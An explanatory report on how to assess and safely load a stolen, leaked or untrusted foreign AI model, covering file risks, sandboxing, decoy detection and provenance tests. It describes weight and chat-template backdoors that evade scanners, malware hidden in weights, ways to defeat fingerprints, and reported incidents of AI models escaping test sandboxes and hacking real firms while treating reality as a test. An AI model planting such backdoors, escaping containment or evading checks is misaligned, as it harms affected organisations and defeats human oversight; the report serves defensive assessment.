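# Assessing and Safely Using a Captured or Untrusted Foreign AI Model

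## What is a captured or untrusted foreign AI model?

An AI model is captured when someone holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training, without the developer's consent or help. A model is untrusted when its holder cannot rule out harmful behaviour, whether someone planted it or it arose in training. Every captured model starts out untrusted, as do most open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights but usually keep the training data private. Foreign models are harder to assess because the holder can rarely inspect the developer's offices, question its staff or compel it to answer.

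Engineers can read the instructions in suspect software, or at least reconstruct them. A model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet list everything the model will do by examining them. An assessor has to rely on tests and partial readings of the model's internal activity, often with no one to ask about the model.

### The files, and what does not come with them

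Most of the models in question are language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. A working one consists of several parts:

- The weights take up nearly all the space. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. At two bytes per number, 30 billion weights fill about 60 gigabytes.
- The tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a number. The network works only on those numbers.
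- The configuration is a short file that records the shape of the network, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are.
- The chat template turns a conversation into one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is.
- The inference code reads the configuration, loads the weights and does the arithmetic that yields each next token.

Someone with only the weights can rebuild some of the other parts. They can work out much of the configuration from the dimensions of the stored tables, and they can run many common designs with standard inference code. A missing tokenizer is a bigger problem, because without it nobody knows which word each number stands for.

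Small mismatches matter too, because they can change what a model does without stopping it from running. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted hidden behaviours in models as an experiment and cautions that whether they appear depends on the surrounding text, the configuration and the software that runs the model. An assessor who writes a substitute chat template may therefore be testing a slightly different system from the one the developer ran, and that difference alone could keep a hidden behaviour from appearing.

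The files also leave out most of what the developer knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts weights, which are a discrete digital object stored in one place, with the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper is written for developers who want to protect that know-how, but the contrast also applies to anyone who obtains the files. They have the model but little information about how it was made, although the paper adds that weights can reveal some of the methods used.

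Missing training data is probably the most serious gap for an assessor, who could otherwise search it for poisoned documents or use it to train a clean model for comparison. A holder may also lack the developer's test results and the tools around the model, such as search, code execution and the filters that check its answers.

What remains is still very valuable. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, and a thief can reproduce the model's capabilities without doing any of the research. Many of the safeguards are also in the weights, so whoever holds the weights can remove those safeguards.

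### Theft, seizure, leak and publication

How the holder came by the model changes what there is to suspect.

Someone who steals a model has the most reason to suspect a trap, because developers know that others want their weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, reports that Irregular and RAND identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. A developer who expects a break-in can leave a false, weakened or sabotaged model as a decoy where a thief will mistake it for the real one. The developer can also put tripwires in the model files. NVIDIA has described adding small ones, called "canaries", to files in a common format to help an owner detect the loss. Even without a trap, the thief may have taken an old or unfinished version.

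However, a developer has little reason to plant a backdoor against foreigners in the copy it uses for its own work. If a thief took that copy, it may be less likely to contain a deliberate trap than a file prepared for outsiders, but it is hard to know which one the thief took.

Seizure means that police, soldiers or some other authority take the machines that run a model. They may get the whole working system, with its inference code, templates and logs, and perhaps people to question. They would suspect tampering before the seizure, since an owner with an hour's warning could delete or alter files. A captured military system may contain familiar public models, plus whatever the military user added to them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that US congressional investigators examined a July 2026 tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that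 required DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model family. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

In a leak, someone with legitimate access passes the model on. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating through a public file-sharing link. The recipient often does not know who released the file, why they released it, or how many people handled it on the way. A rival could also stage a leak to deliver a decoy.

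There is much less reason to fear that a model is bait if it was openly published. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. The developer meant outsiders to use the model, and everyone can download the same file, so thousands of other people could find a trap meant for one victim. But the developer also knew that foreigners would run and test the model, and could have prepared it with both in mind.

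Once a model's weights are published, the developer can also no longer observe or trace their use, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. This helps wary users, who can run the model on their own servers without sending anything to the developer, whereas using the same model through the developer's app does send the developer data.

In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is often called theft, but the resulting model is not a captured one. It is a new model that imitates some of the original's abilities, and the developer never holds the original's weights. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot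 AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models since 2024.

### How common each case is

Thefts of model weights are hard to count because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce them. No state or laboratory has published an assessment of a stolen frontier model, and any that exist are presumably secret. Public knowledge of how to assess such a model comes instead from Chinese open-weight models and models in which researchers deliberately planted flaws.

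At least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment that treats them as a security threat. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives a more neutral account, reporting that developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models and that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has begun releasing weights.

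The most detailed evidence on American use dates from November 20, 2026, when the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report. The inquiry began in April and looked at where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Three companies supplied documents and briefings:

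| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb (short-term rentals) | Customised Qwen models on US-based servers. An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | 25 Chinese model families in use, each with at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Replacing one of the models could take up to six months, though most other uses could move almost at once. |
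| Anysphere (maker of the coding tool Cursor) | Composer 2, its flagship model, rests on a base model from Moonshot AI. |

The committees call these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They also report that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. According to Smalley's summary of the findings in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), companies adopt the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

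However, Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate what American businesses buy, according to spending data from the payments company Ramp that Fortune (2026) reported in August. The data also show at least a minor shift towards open-weight models. The download and spending figures can both be right, because companies can use a model without paying its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer anything, so their use would not appear as a payment to one. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one download can serve millions of customers and an automated script can download the same file every night without anyone using it. The 41 percent figure is best read as a sign of wide interest. The company figures are more reliable because the companies supplied them, but the committees chose those companies to support a warning, and their report urges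 limits on such models in government work.

The Anysphere case matters most for an assessor because it shows that a company can run an untrusted foreign model under an American brand name without knowing it. The Chinese origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The committees note that a model can be adapted and renamed as it passes from product to product, and that tracing it is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

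### Who could have put something in it

Much of the worry concerns backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, context or fact. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for everybody except the employees of one ministry, with the ministry's name as the trigger.

The developer has the best opportunity to tamper with a model, since it controls the data, the training and the final file. If the developer did the tampering, the assessor also has the least to compare the model against, because a clean version may never have existed.

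The developer's government may be able to give it orders. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that Chinese law compels companies to give "technical support and assistance" to public security authorities on request. That is a reason to take the possibility of a government-ordered backdoor seriously, but it is not evidence that any agency has ever asked for one. A developer that could lose customers over a backdoor would also have reasons to resist.

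An outsider could poison the training data without the developer's knowledge. Developers collect text from the public web, where anyone can post, and they also buy data. Forbes estimates that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories, though Bot Mutiny notes that the House committees treat this figure as reported and unconfirmed. Nobody has accused those firms of tampering, but their sales show that a "Chinese" model contains material from many sources, including some in the United States, which now distrusts it.

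A middleman can alter a copy of a model between the developer and the user, and Tanveer showed that this can take little work. Tanveer altered Phi-2, a small open model with 2.78 billion parameters, so that it produced a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. The procedure took 332 seconds and changed about 5,600 parameters, or 0.0002 percent of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position checked.

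Eight prompts are a weak test, and the planted output was harmless. The result also did not hold for every model. An altered version of the much smaller GPT-2 changed far more than Tanveer's limit for an unnoticeable change. Still, the experiment shows why a checksum gives only limited assurance. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and a match proves that two files are identical, but not that either is harmless. A middleman who supplies both the altered file and its checksum can make them match. The best protection against a middleman is a trusted copy of the original, because comparing the two files reveals the changes. Users of published models can often get such a copy, but someone who has stolen a model usually cannot.

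Training can also produce harmful behaviour that no one intended, even in a developer's own models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that the company's systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI firm. An assessor who found the same tendency in a captured model might easily mistake it for sabotage. Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions may be unintended too. Some Chinese models write less secure code after a politically sensitive prompt, and an outside assessor might not be able to tell whether this is a planted rule or a side effect of political training.

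### What the assessor wants to know

Assessors try to determine whether the model is genuine, whether it hides anything, how capable it is, and what it can safely be used for.

The meaning of "genuine" depends on how the holder got the model. For a thief, it means the model the developer relies on. For a company that downloaded a model, it means the exact file the developer released, along with its provenance, which includes who trained it, from which earlier model and on what data. The search for hidden behaviour covers both backdoors and goals that the model acquired in training but does not show during testing. Capability is hard to measure from exam scores alone, because a model can score below its true ability, either because the developer designed it to or because the model does so deliberately.

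Not every holder needs all the answers. An intelligence agency that wants to know how far a rival has advanced can keep the model on an isolated machine indefinitely. A backdoor would matter little unless it distorted the test results, but a decoy would lead the agency to underestimate the rival. For Airbnb, a backdoor matters more than a decoy. The company can measure directly whether a model summarises support calls well enough, and it does not matter whether the developer has kept back a stronger one. But it also needs to know whether the model will behave with real customers as it did in testing.

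## How can its files be opened safely?

Opening a suspect model brings two dangers. Loading the files may run ordinary malicious code, such as a script that steals passwords, just as opening an infected download would. The model itself may also do harm once it is running, especially if it can run commands or use the internet. Either danger can occur without the other, so files with no malicious code can still hold a model with a backdoor.

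Security analysts have handled malicious code for decades, and most of their methods also apply to model files. Containing a capable model is a newer problem, and two leading laboratories failed to do it in 2026.

### Why loading a model can run code

Weights are only numbers, but loading them can be dangerous because many developers save them in pickle, a format from the programming language Python. *Pickle Scanning*, a guide from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, describes pickle as the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and those instructions can tell Python to call a function. An attacker can use this to run any command on the machine while the file is loading, before anyone has asked the model a question.

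Some models also come with their own Python code, because standard inference software does not support their design. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 1.74 percent of repositories on Hugging Face (36,697 of about 2.1 million) and 4.65 percent of those on ModelScope, a Chinese platform. Models with such code include prominent ones such as DeepSeek-R1. The code runs only if the user switches on a setting called "trust_remote_code", and it then has the same powers as any other program the user starts. Many developers in the online discussions the researchers read thought the setting only let the software read descriptive information.

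The chat template is usually a small program too, and it runs every time someone sends the model a message. In 2024 a researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a program for running models, let malicious templates execute commands on the computer. Its developers fixed the flaw, but the fix doesn't stop templates that target the model instead of the computer. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models without changing the weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added hidden instructions to the text that the model received. Average accuracy on factual questions then fell from 90 percent to 15 percent, while answers to messages without the phrase showed no measurable decline.

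These altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. The scanners look for code that attacks a computer, and a template like this contains none.

### What safetensors prevents

According to the security company Checkmarx, Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, with the AI groups EleutherAI and Stability AI. A safetensors file holds tables of numbers and a short description of them, with no instructions to carry out. 8kSec, another security company, compares it to an image file, and pickle to a program that runs when opened. Either format can store the same weights.

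Safetensors therefore removes only the danger from pickle. A repository can offer its weights in safetensors and still include custom Python code or a poisoned chat template. The format also preserves any backdoor the model learned in training.

The safetensors format also doesn't show who made a file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, a security company, found a way to impersonate the Hugging Face service that converts pickle files to safetensors, and that an attacker could have used this method to replace other people's models. An assessor who receives a pickle file is better off converting it personally, on an isolated machine because the conversion may involve loading the pickle.

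### Malicious uploads

Attackers have already used model repositories to spread malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but also told users to run a script. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows machines, this installed a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

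The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer says that number was almost certainly inflated. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical scripts in six repositories under another account, some of them named after DeepSeek and Qwen models. Someone looking for a Chinese model could have downloaded malware unrelated to its developer. Using safetensors would not have prevented this, because the malicious code was in a separate script.

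It is hard to say how common such uploads are. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the security company JFrog, which counted 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. Some of the models that scanners flag are probably not attacks. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside weights is not always malicious, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces many flagged models to a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made them.

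However, scanners also miss things. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of detecting malicious models by watching them run, lists uploads with names such as "pickle-scanner-bypass" and "modelscan-bypass". Most had no downloads, and their makers were evidently testing the scanners. Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged almost none of these uploads. Even so, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms compared by Siddiq and colleagues that had comprehensive automated scanning. None of the five fully isolated the custom code that runs during loading.

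### Malware hidden inside weights

Researchers have also hidden malware in the weights themselves. EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that Verma and Patel describe, used the weights' least significant binary digits, which contribute so little to each number that changing them barely affects the model's answers.

A later method, MaleficNet, is harder to detect. It spreads the program over many weights, using a technique from radio communication, and adds error correction so the program can be recovered intact. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* reports that the altered models lost little or no performance, and that the malware detectors and statistical tests the researchers tried did not find the program.

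These are laboratory demonstrations, and the hidden program does nothing until other code extracts it from the weights and runs it. An assessor can block the most obvious way of doing that by reading all the code that came with the model and loading the weights with trusted software. The few kilobytes of readable code therefore deserve more attention at this stage than the many gigabytes of weights.

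### Examining the files step by step

Analysts study malware either by examining the files without running them (static analysis) or by running them and watching what happens (dynamic analysis). Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013), published by NIST, the American standards agency, covers both. The guide predates today's language models, but its procedure needs few changes.

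The assessor first records where each file came from, computes its checksum and keeps an untouched copy on write-protected storage. The assessor can compare the checksums with those that security companies publish for known malicious files, and with those of the developer's own release if there is one. The checksums can also be used later to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. Campus Technology's *Your 5-Step Malware-Analysis Toolkit* (2010) recommends carrying malware into the laboratory on CDs, because malicious software cannot escape by copying itself onto a finished disc. A 60-gigabyte model would fill more than 80 CDs, so a drive with a physical write-protect switch is more practical.

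The next step is static analysis, which for a pickle file means listing the functions it would call. Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, can refuse every function that isn't on a permitted list, according to the company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). This is safer than using a list of forbidden functions, since an attacker only has to find one dangerous function that the forbidden list omits. Antivirus software may likewise miss a trap that a developer set for a thief, because the trap would be tailored to its victim. NIST warns that antivirus software recognises known malware well but often misses malware tailored to one victim.

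Someone also has to read the Python code, though some of it matters more than the rest. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from model repositories and found that only 67,009 could run during loading. Automated checkers are of limited help. On Hugging Face, 78 percent of one tool's findings were "assert" statements, which are common and mostly harmless. Most matches from a tool that searches for malware signatures concerned a 3D graphics format.

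The assessor can compare the chat template line by line with the developer's official version, as Fogel and colleagues recommend. They counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file, so most templates should match a familiar one. If there is no official version, the assessor can still read the whole template, which is short. Logging the exact text that reaches the model also helps, because an attacker can disguise added lines in the template. An inserted instruction would appear in the log once something triggered it.

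The assessor loads the model only after this, in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running suspect software. NIST recommends a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The assessor can monitor it from the real computer, which stays clean unless an infection escapes through a flaw in the virtualisation software. Because of that risk, neither machine should hold passwords, private documents or other models.

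Loading a model is more predictable than running most software. The loading program reads the model's files, reserves memory and copies numbers into it. These steps don't require reading saved passwords or contacting an unfamiliar internet address, so an assessor who logs every file access and network request has a good chance of noticing if the program does either.

Cutting the internet connection makes the test safer but less informative. A disconnected machine running the fake Privacy Filter would have shown one failed request and nothing after it. HiddenLayer learned where the stolen data went by letting the malware run in a sandbox. Campus Technology suggests that investigators who need that information use a separate internet line and connect it only when necessary. An assessor who only wants to know whether the files are safe can stop at the failed request. A thief has an extra reason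 to stay offline, because a tripwire in the files could alert the owner.

Disconnecting carries a small risk. NIST warns that some malware overwrites the disk when it loses its connection, which is another reason to work only on copies.

The last step is to erase the sandbox and restore a clean image. HiddenLayer similarly advised anyone who had run the fake model's script on Windows to reinstall the whole system rather than try to clean it. Even that may not be enough against a state, because malware can alter the built-in software that starts a computer, and that change survives erasing the disk. An assessor who fears such malware might never return the machine to ordinary use.

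### Malware that detects the sandbox

Malicious files can seem harmless in a test run, because some malware checks where it is running. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter looked for signs of four common virtualisation products and for the tools that analysts use. It also checked for a small disk, a small screen, little memory and few processors, which are typical of a cheap test machine. Malware that finds such signs can change its behaviour, for example by doing nothing until it reaches a real victim.

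Analysts can respond by making the test machine look like an ordinary one or using a physical computer. They can also look for the checks in the program itself. HiddenLayer found messages such as "Disk too small" and "CPU count too low" in the file. Static analysis can reveal behaviour that a test run does not, which is why analysts use both.

### When the model has tools

If a language model has tools, a separate program reads some of the text it writes as commands and carries them out. The model can then do whatever that program has permission to do, so it is safest to test the model without tools first, then add them one at a time.

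It also makes sense to use two machines, one to hold the weights and run the model, and another to carry out its commands. The only link between them should be a narrow channel for text. That way, a model that gains control of the second machine still cannot reach its own weights or the assessor's records.

OpenAI's models hacked the AI firm Hugging Face during tests in July 2026. They had got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic models also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces those cases to a misconfiguration that had left an internet connection open.

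The main lesson from Anthropic's cases is that someone has to check the isolation before each test. Anthropic and its testing partner believed the machines were offline, and the models were told the same in their instructions. Checking the logs afterwards was a poor substitute. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents, but missed a fourth, from January, which it discovered only in August. It believes none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

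OpenAI's case is more worrying for an assessor because the models got past controls that were in place, so a correct configuration would not have been enough. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now requires a sandbox with no internet access by default, a check of that isolation before every evaluation, and a monitor that can stop a run as it happens. An assessor with a captured model can go further and run the whole system in a room with no network cable, since the weights are already on site.

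Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model under test first try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, and report any weakness it finds. This works less well for an untrusted model, because a model with a hidden goal could find a way out and not report it. A different, trusted model should test the sandbox instead.

These precautions are easy to keep up during an assessment, when the model isn't being used for real work, but much harder in everyday use, where a model without access to anything is of limited value.

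### Is a well-behaved model like quiet malware?

A model that behaves well under examination can resemble malware that does nothing in a sandbox. A backdoor that activates on a certain date works much like malware that activates only when it finds a larger disk, and some models detect when they are being tested. In both cases, one remedy is to make the test resemble real use.

An assessor of a model has one advantage over a malware analyst. Malware can inspect the machine it runs on, but a model without tools receives only the text the assessor supplies. The assessor therefore controls every clue the model receives and can repeat a test with one detail changed.

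Anthropic used this method to study its incidents, and the results show that a model's view of its surroundings is much less dependable than a check for disk size. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, repeatedly stated that the real internet was a simulation. It once took the 2026 date on the machines as proof that they had been staged. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

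Malware hides its harmful behaviour when it detects a test. This model did almost the reverse, causing harm in the real world and describing it as a test. An assessor should therefore not assume that a model switches between two ways of behaving depending on whether it classifies its situation as a test.

The comparison fails most seriously because weights, unlike code, contain no readable instructions. An analyst can find and remove a program's check for a virtual machine to see what the rest of the program does, but an assessor who suspects that a model has hidden behavior has no equivalent instruction to remove.

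## Is it the real model or a decoy?

A captured model's files cannot prove which model it is, since anyone can write any name in a configuration file. Asking the model is no more reliable, because models sometimes misstate their origin. In the conversations that *STEMMA* (2026) analyses, most of the models that did so claimed to come from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Even a correct answer proves little, because developers can train a model to give any name they like. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on output from OpenAI's GPT models, yet *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that it mostly named Microsoft as its maker.

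The holder can get better evidence by comparing the model's answers with those of the rival's public service, and its weights with those of models whose history is known. Researchers developed nearly all of these tests to catch people who copy models or quietly swap one for another, so the evidence that they work comes from open-weight models and commercial services.

### Comparing its answers with the public service

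Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A single mismatch between the captured copy and the public service therefore doesn't show that they are different models. The holder needs a two-sample test, which checks whether the answers from the copy and the service differ more than two sets of answers from one model would.

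Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for customers who suspect that a hosting company is running an altered version of the model they pay for. In their main experiments, both systems continued the same 25 scraps of Wikipedia text, about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages of those counts:

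discrepancy = (average match among the copy's answers) + (average match among the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the copy's answers and the service's)

Suppose two answers from the copy match at 6 positions on average, two from the service also match at 6, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service at only 5. The discrepancy is then 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. For identical models it should be close to zero. To check whether the 2 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a value of 2 or more, the tester concludes that the two systems differ.

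With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, so it typically detected a real alteration, such as compressed weights or an added watermark, about three times in four. It also detected light fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) more than half the time. When Gao and colleagues swapped in a different model, the test always detected the swap unless the two models were closely related. It distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B only 76 percent of the time.

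That exception matters for detecting decoys because a slightly older related model is one of the easiest substitutes for an owner to find. More answers make the test stronger, and the holder can generate any number from the captured copy. Answers from the service are also cheap, as each audit in the study cost less than a dollar.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a genuine copy could also fail the test. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Hosting companies compress models to save money and sometimes set them up incorrectly. A genuine captured copy could differ from the public service because it is run with a substitute chat template or without the hidden instructions that the service adds to every conversation. The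 holder should try to remove those differences before suspecting a decoy.

Someone who has the weights can also use a test that needs fewer answers from the service, because they can see the probability that their local copy assigns to every possible token. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from the local copy, then checks how highly the copy would have ranked the tokens that the service chose. The ranks should be spread evenly if the two models are the same, and they tend to bunch together if the models differ.

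Both tests assume that the service returns the model's normal answers, and it may not. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American security agencies advised AI developers to give worse answers to accounts they suspect of copying a model, without telling the account holders. A foreign laboratory that sent a long series of test prompts could receive these worse answers and wrongly conclude that its genuine copy was a fake. Answers that the service gave to ordinary customers before the theft would be a safer reference.

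### When the model was never public

A laboratory's most valuable model may be unreleased. The holder then cannot compare the captured copy with a public service, but may have some of the real model's output, for example in logs taken from the same machines. The holder can give the copy the logged prompts and check whether it would have been likely to produce the logged answers. This test works only if the logs are genuine, and an owner who prepared a careful decoy could have used it to generate matching logs.

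Without any known output from the real model, the holder can check whether the captured model's output resembles that of the developer's public models. Current AI models are good at this. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models who had written them. The three best judges named the right laboratory for about 98 percent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They were much worse at naming the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of them, did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

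Style can suggest that a file came from a particular laboratory, but not that it is the laboratory's secret new model, because a decoy made from one of the laboratory's older models would have much the same style.

The circumstances of the theft may be more informative. A file copied from a machine that was serving the developer's own staff is more likely to be genuine than one from a folder with an inviting name and no sign of use. If the thief obtained copies from two unconnected places, matching checksums would be further evidence that the model is real, since the owner would have had to plant the same decoy in both.

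### Testing descent from the weights

An owner could make a cheap decoy by training a public open-weight model a little further and renaming it. Comparing its weights with those of public models is a very good way to expose this.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models began from the same random numbers. Before training, a developer fills a network with random values, and each of the thousands of units in a layer gets its own. Training changes those values, but further training of a finished model leaves most units recognisably similar. For example, the 17th unit in a layer of the original will still resemble the 17th unit in its further-trained version, a resemblance that is absent between models trained separately.

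The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using no unit twice. It then measures how similar the order of the matched units is in the two models. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing an order at least this similar if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as the original model was trained on. The p-values for the related pairs they list were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

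They also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting values. The test found no relationship between them, so it measures descent rather than resemblance.

The method has helped trace a real leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu-70B to Hugging Face, and people suspected that it belonged to the French company Mistral. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that it descended from Meta's Llama 2 70B. By then, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had acknowledged the leak and explained that it was an old model, which the company had retrained from Llama 2 and shared with early customers. The leaked file was genuine, but it wasn't Mistral's best work.

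Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can reorder its units. If the connections move with them, the model gives the same answers, but the 17th unit is no longer in 17th place, so the basic test fails. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested several simpler comparison methods against this kind of disguise, along with rescaling the weights. One method that had perfectly separated related from unrelated models did no better than chance after reordering.

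Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many language models, each unit in certain layers has two sets of incoming weights, and the layer multiplies their results together. Any reordering of the units has to move both sets in the same way. The second test matches the units of the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings still agree after a reshuffle. The test also works on models of different shapes, and it still recognised a descendant after the researchers retrained one of its layers from scratch. Its guarantee is weaker, because the result behaves like a p-value in experiments but nobody has proved that it is one.

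These tests compare the captured model with other models, so they can rule out a relationship only to models the holder already has. An old, unpublished model from the rival's own archive would seem unrelated to all of them, even if it were a decoy. Descent from a public model also does not prove that the captured model is a decoy. Cursor's flagship model, for example, is built on a Chinese base model, and a thief who took it would still have Cursor's real model.

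### Comparing internal activity

Another approach compares the activity inside two models as they read the same text. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives both models 200 statements and records the activity in one layer. It then works out which statements produce similar activity in each model. The score is close to 1 if the two models group the statements in the same way, and close to 0 if they don't. Because the method compares relationships between statements, it works even if the models have different numbers of units or order them differently.

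In the original experiments, models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average similarity to it of 0.96 across all layers, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Heavy fine-tuning, merging with other models, reordering, and even removing up to 90 percent of the weights in some parts of the network did not hide the relationship. When the researchers trained a model to score differently, the training ruined the model.

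Later studies are less encouraging, mainly because unrelated models can also score highly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared 14 models from seven families and found that the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped. Models trained on similar text may organise it in similar ways. *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF's false alarms also depend on which statements the tester uses. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) made a larger comparison, in which REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of 22 models and among the top three for 21. REEF is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, which the holder can then check with a test on the weights.

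### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

Owners can also mark their models in advance. To plant a fingerprint, the owner usually trains the model to give an unlikely answer to a secret question. If a suspect service gives that answer, the owner has evidence that it is running a copy. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words, that the owner can detect.

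Fingerprints and watermarks can both survive a good deal of ordinary modification. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints after compression and fine-tuning. In an experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark even passed to a new model trained on the marked model's answers.

Fingerprints are much weaker against someone who has the weights and wants to avoid detection. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes against a dishonest host. The owner's checks failed 94 to 100 percent of the time for nine schemes and 65 percent of the time for the tenth, while the model remained useful to ordinary customers.

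A fingerprint is of little use to the holder of a captured model, who doesn't know the secret question that reveals it. Even finding the fingerprint would not prove that the model was genuine, since an owner could put the same mark in a decoy. Developers also plant many fingerprints in the same way as backdoors, so an assessor who found a strange input with a fixed, strange answer might mistake a harmless ownership mark for sabotage.

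### When a foreign model resembles one's own

Distillation makes a model's provenance harder to judge, because a model that learns from another's answers also picks up some of its habits. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which suggests that the practice is common. According to SecureWorld, the agencies allege that Moonshot AI used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they accuse Moonshot AI of drawing on 18 American models in all.

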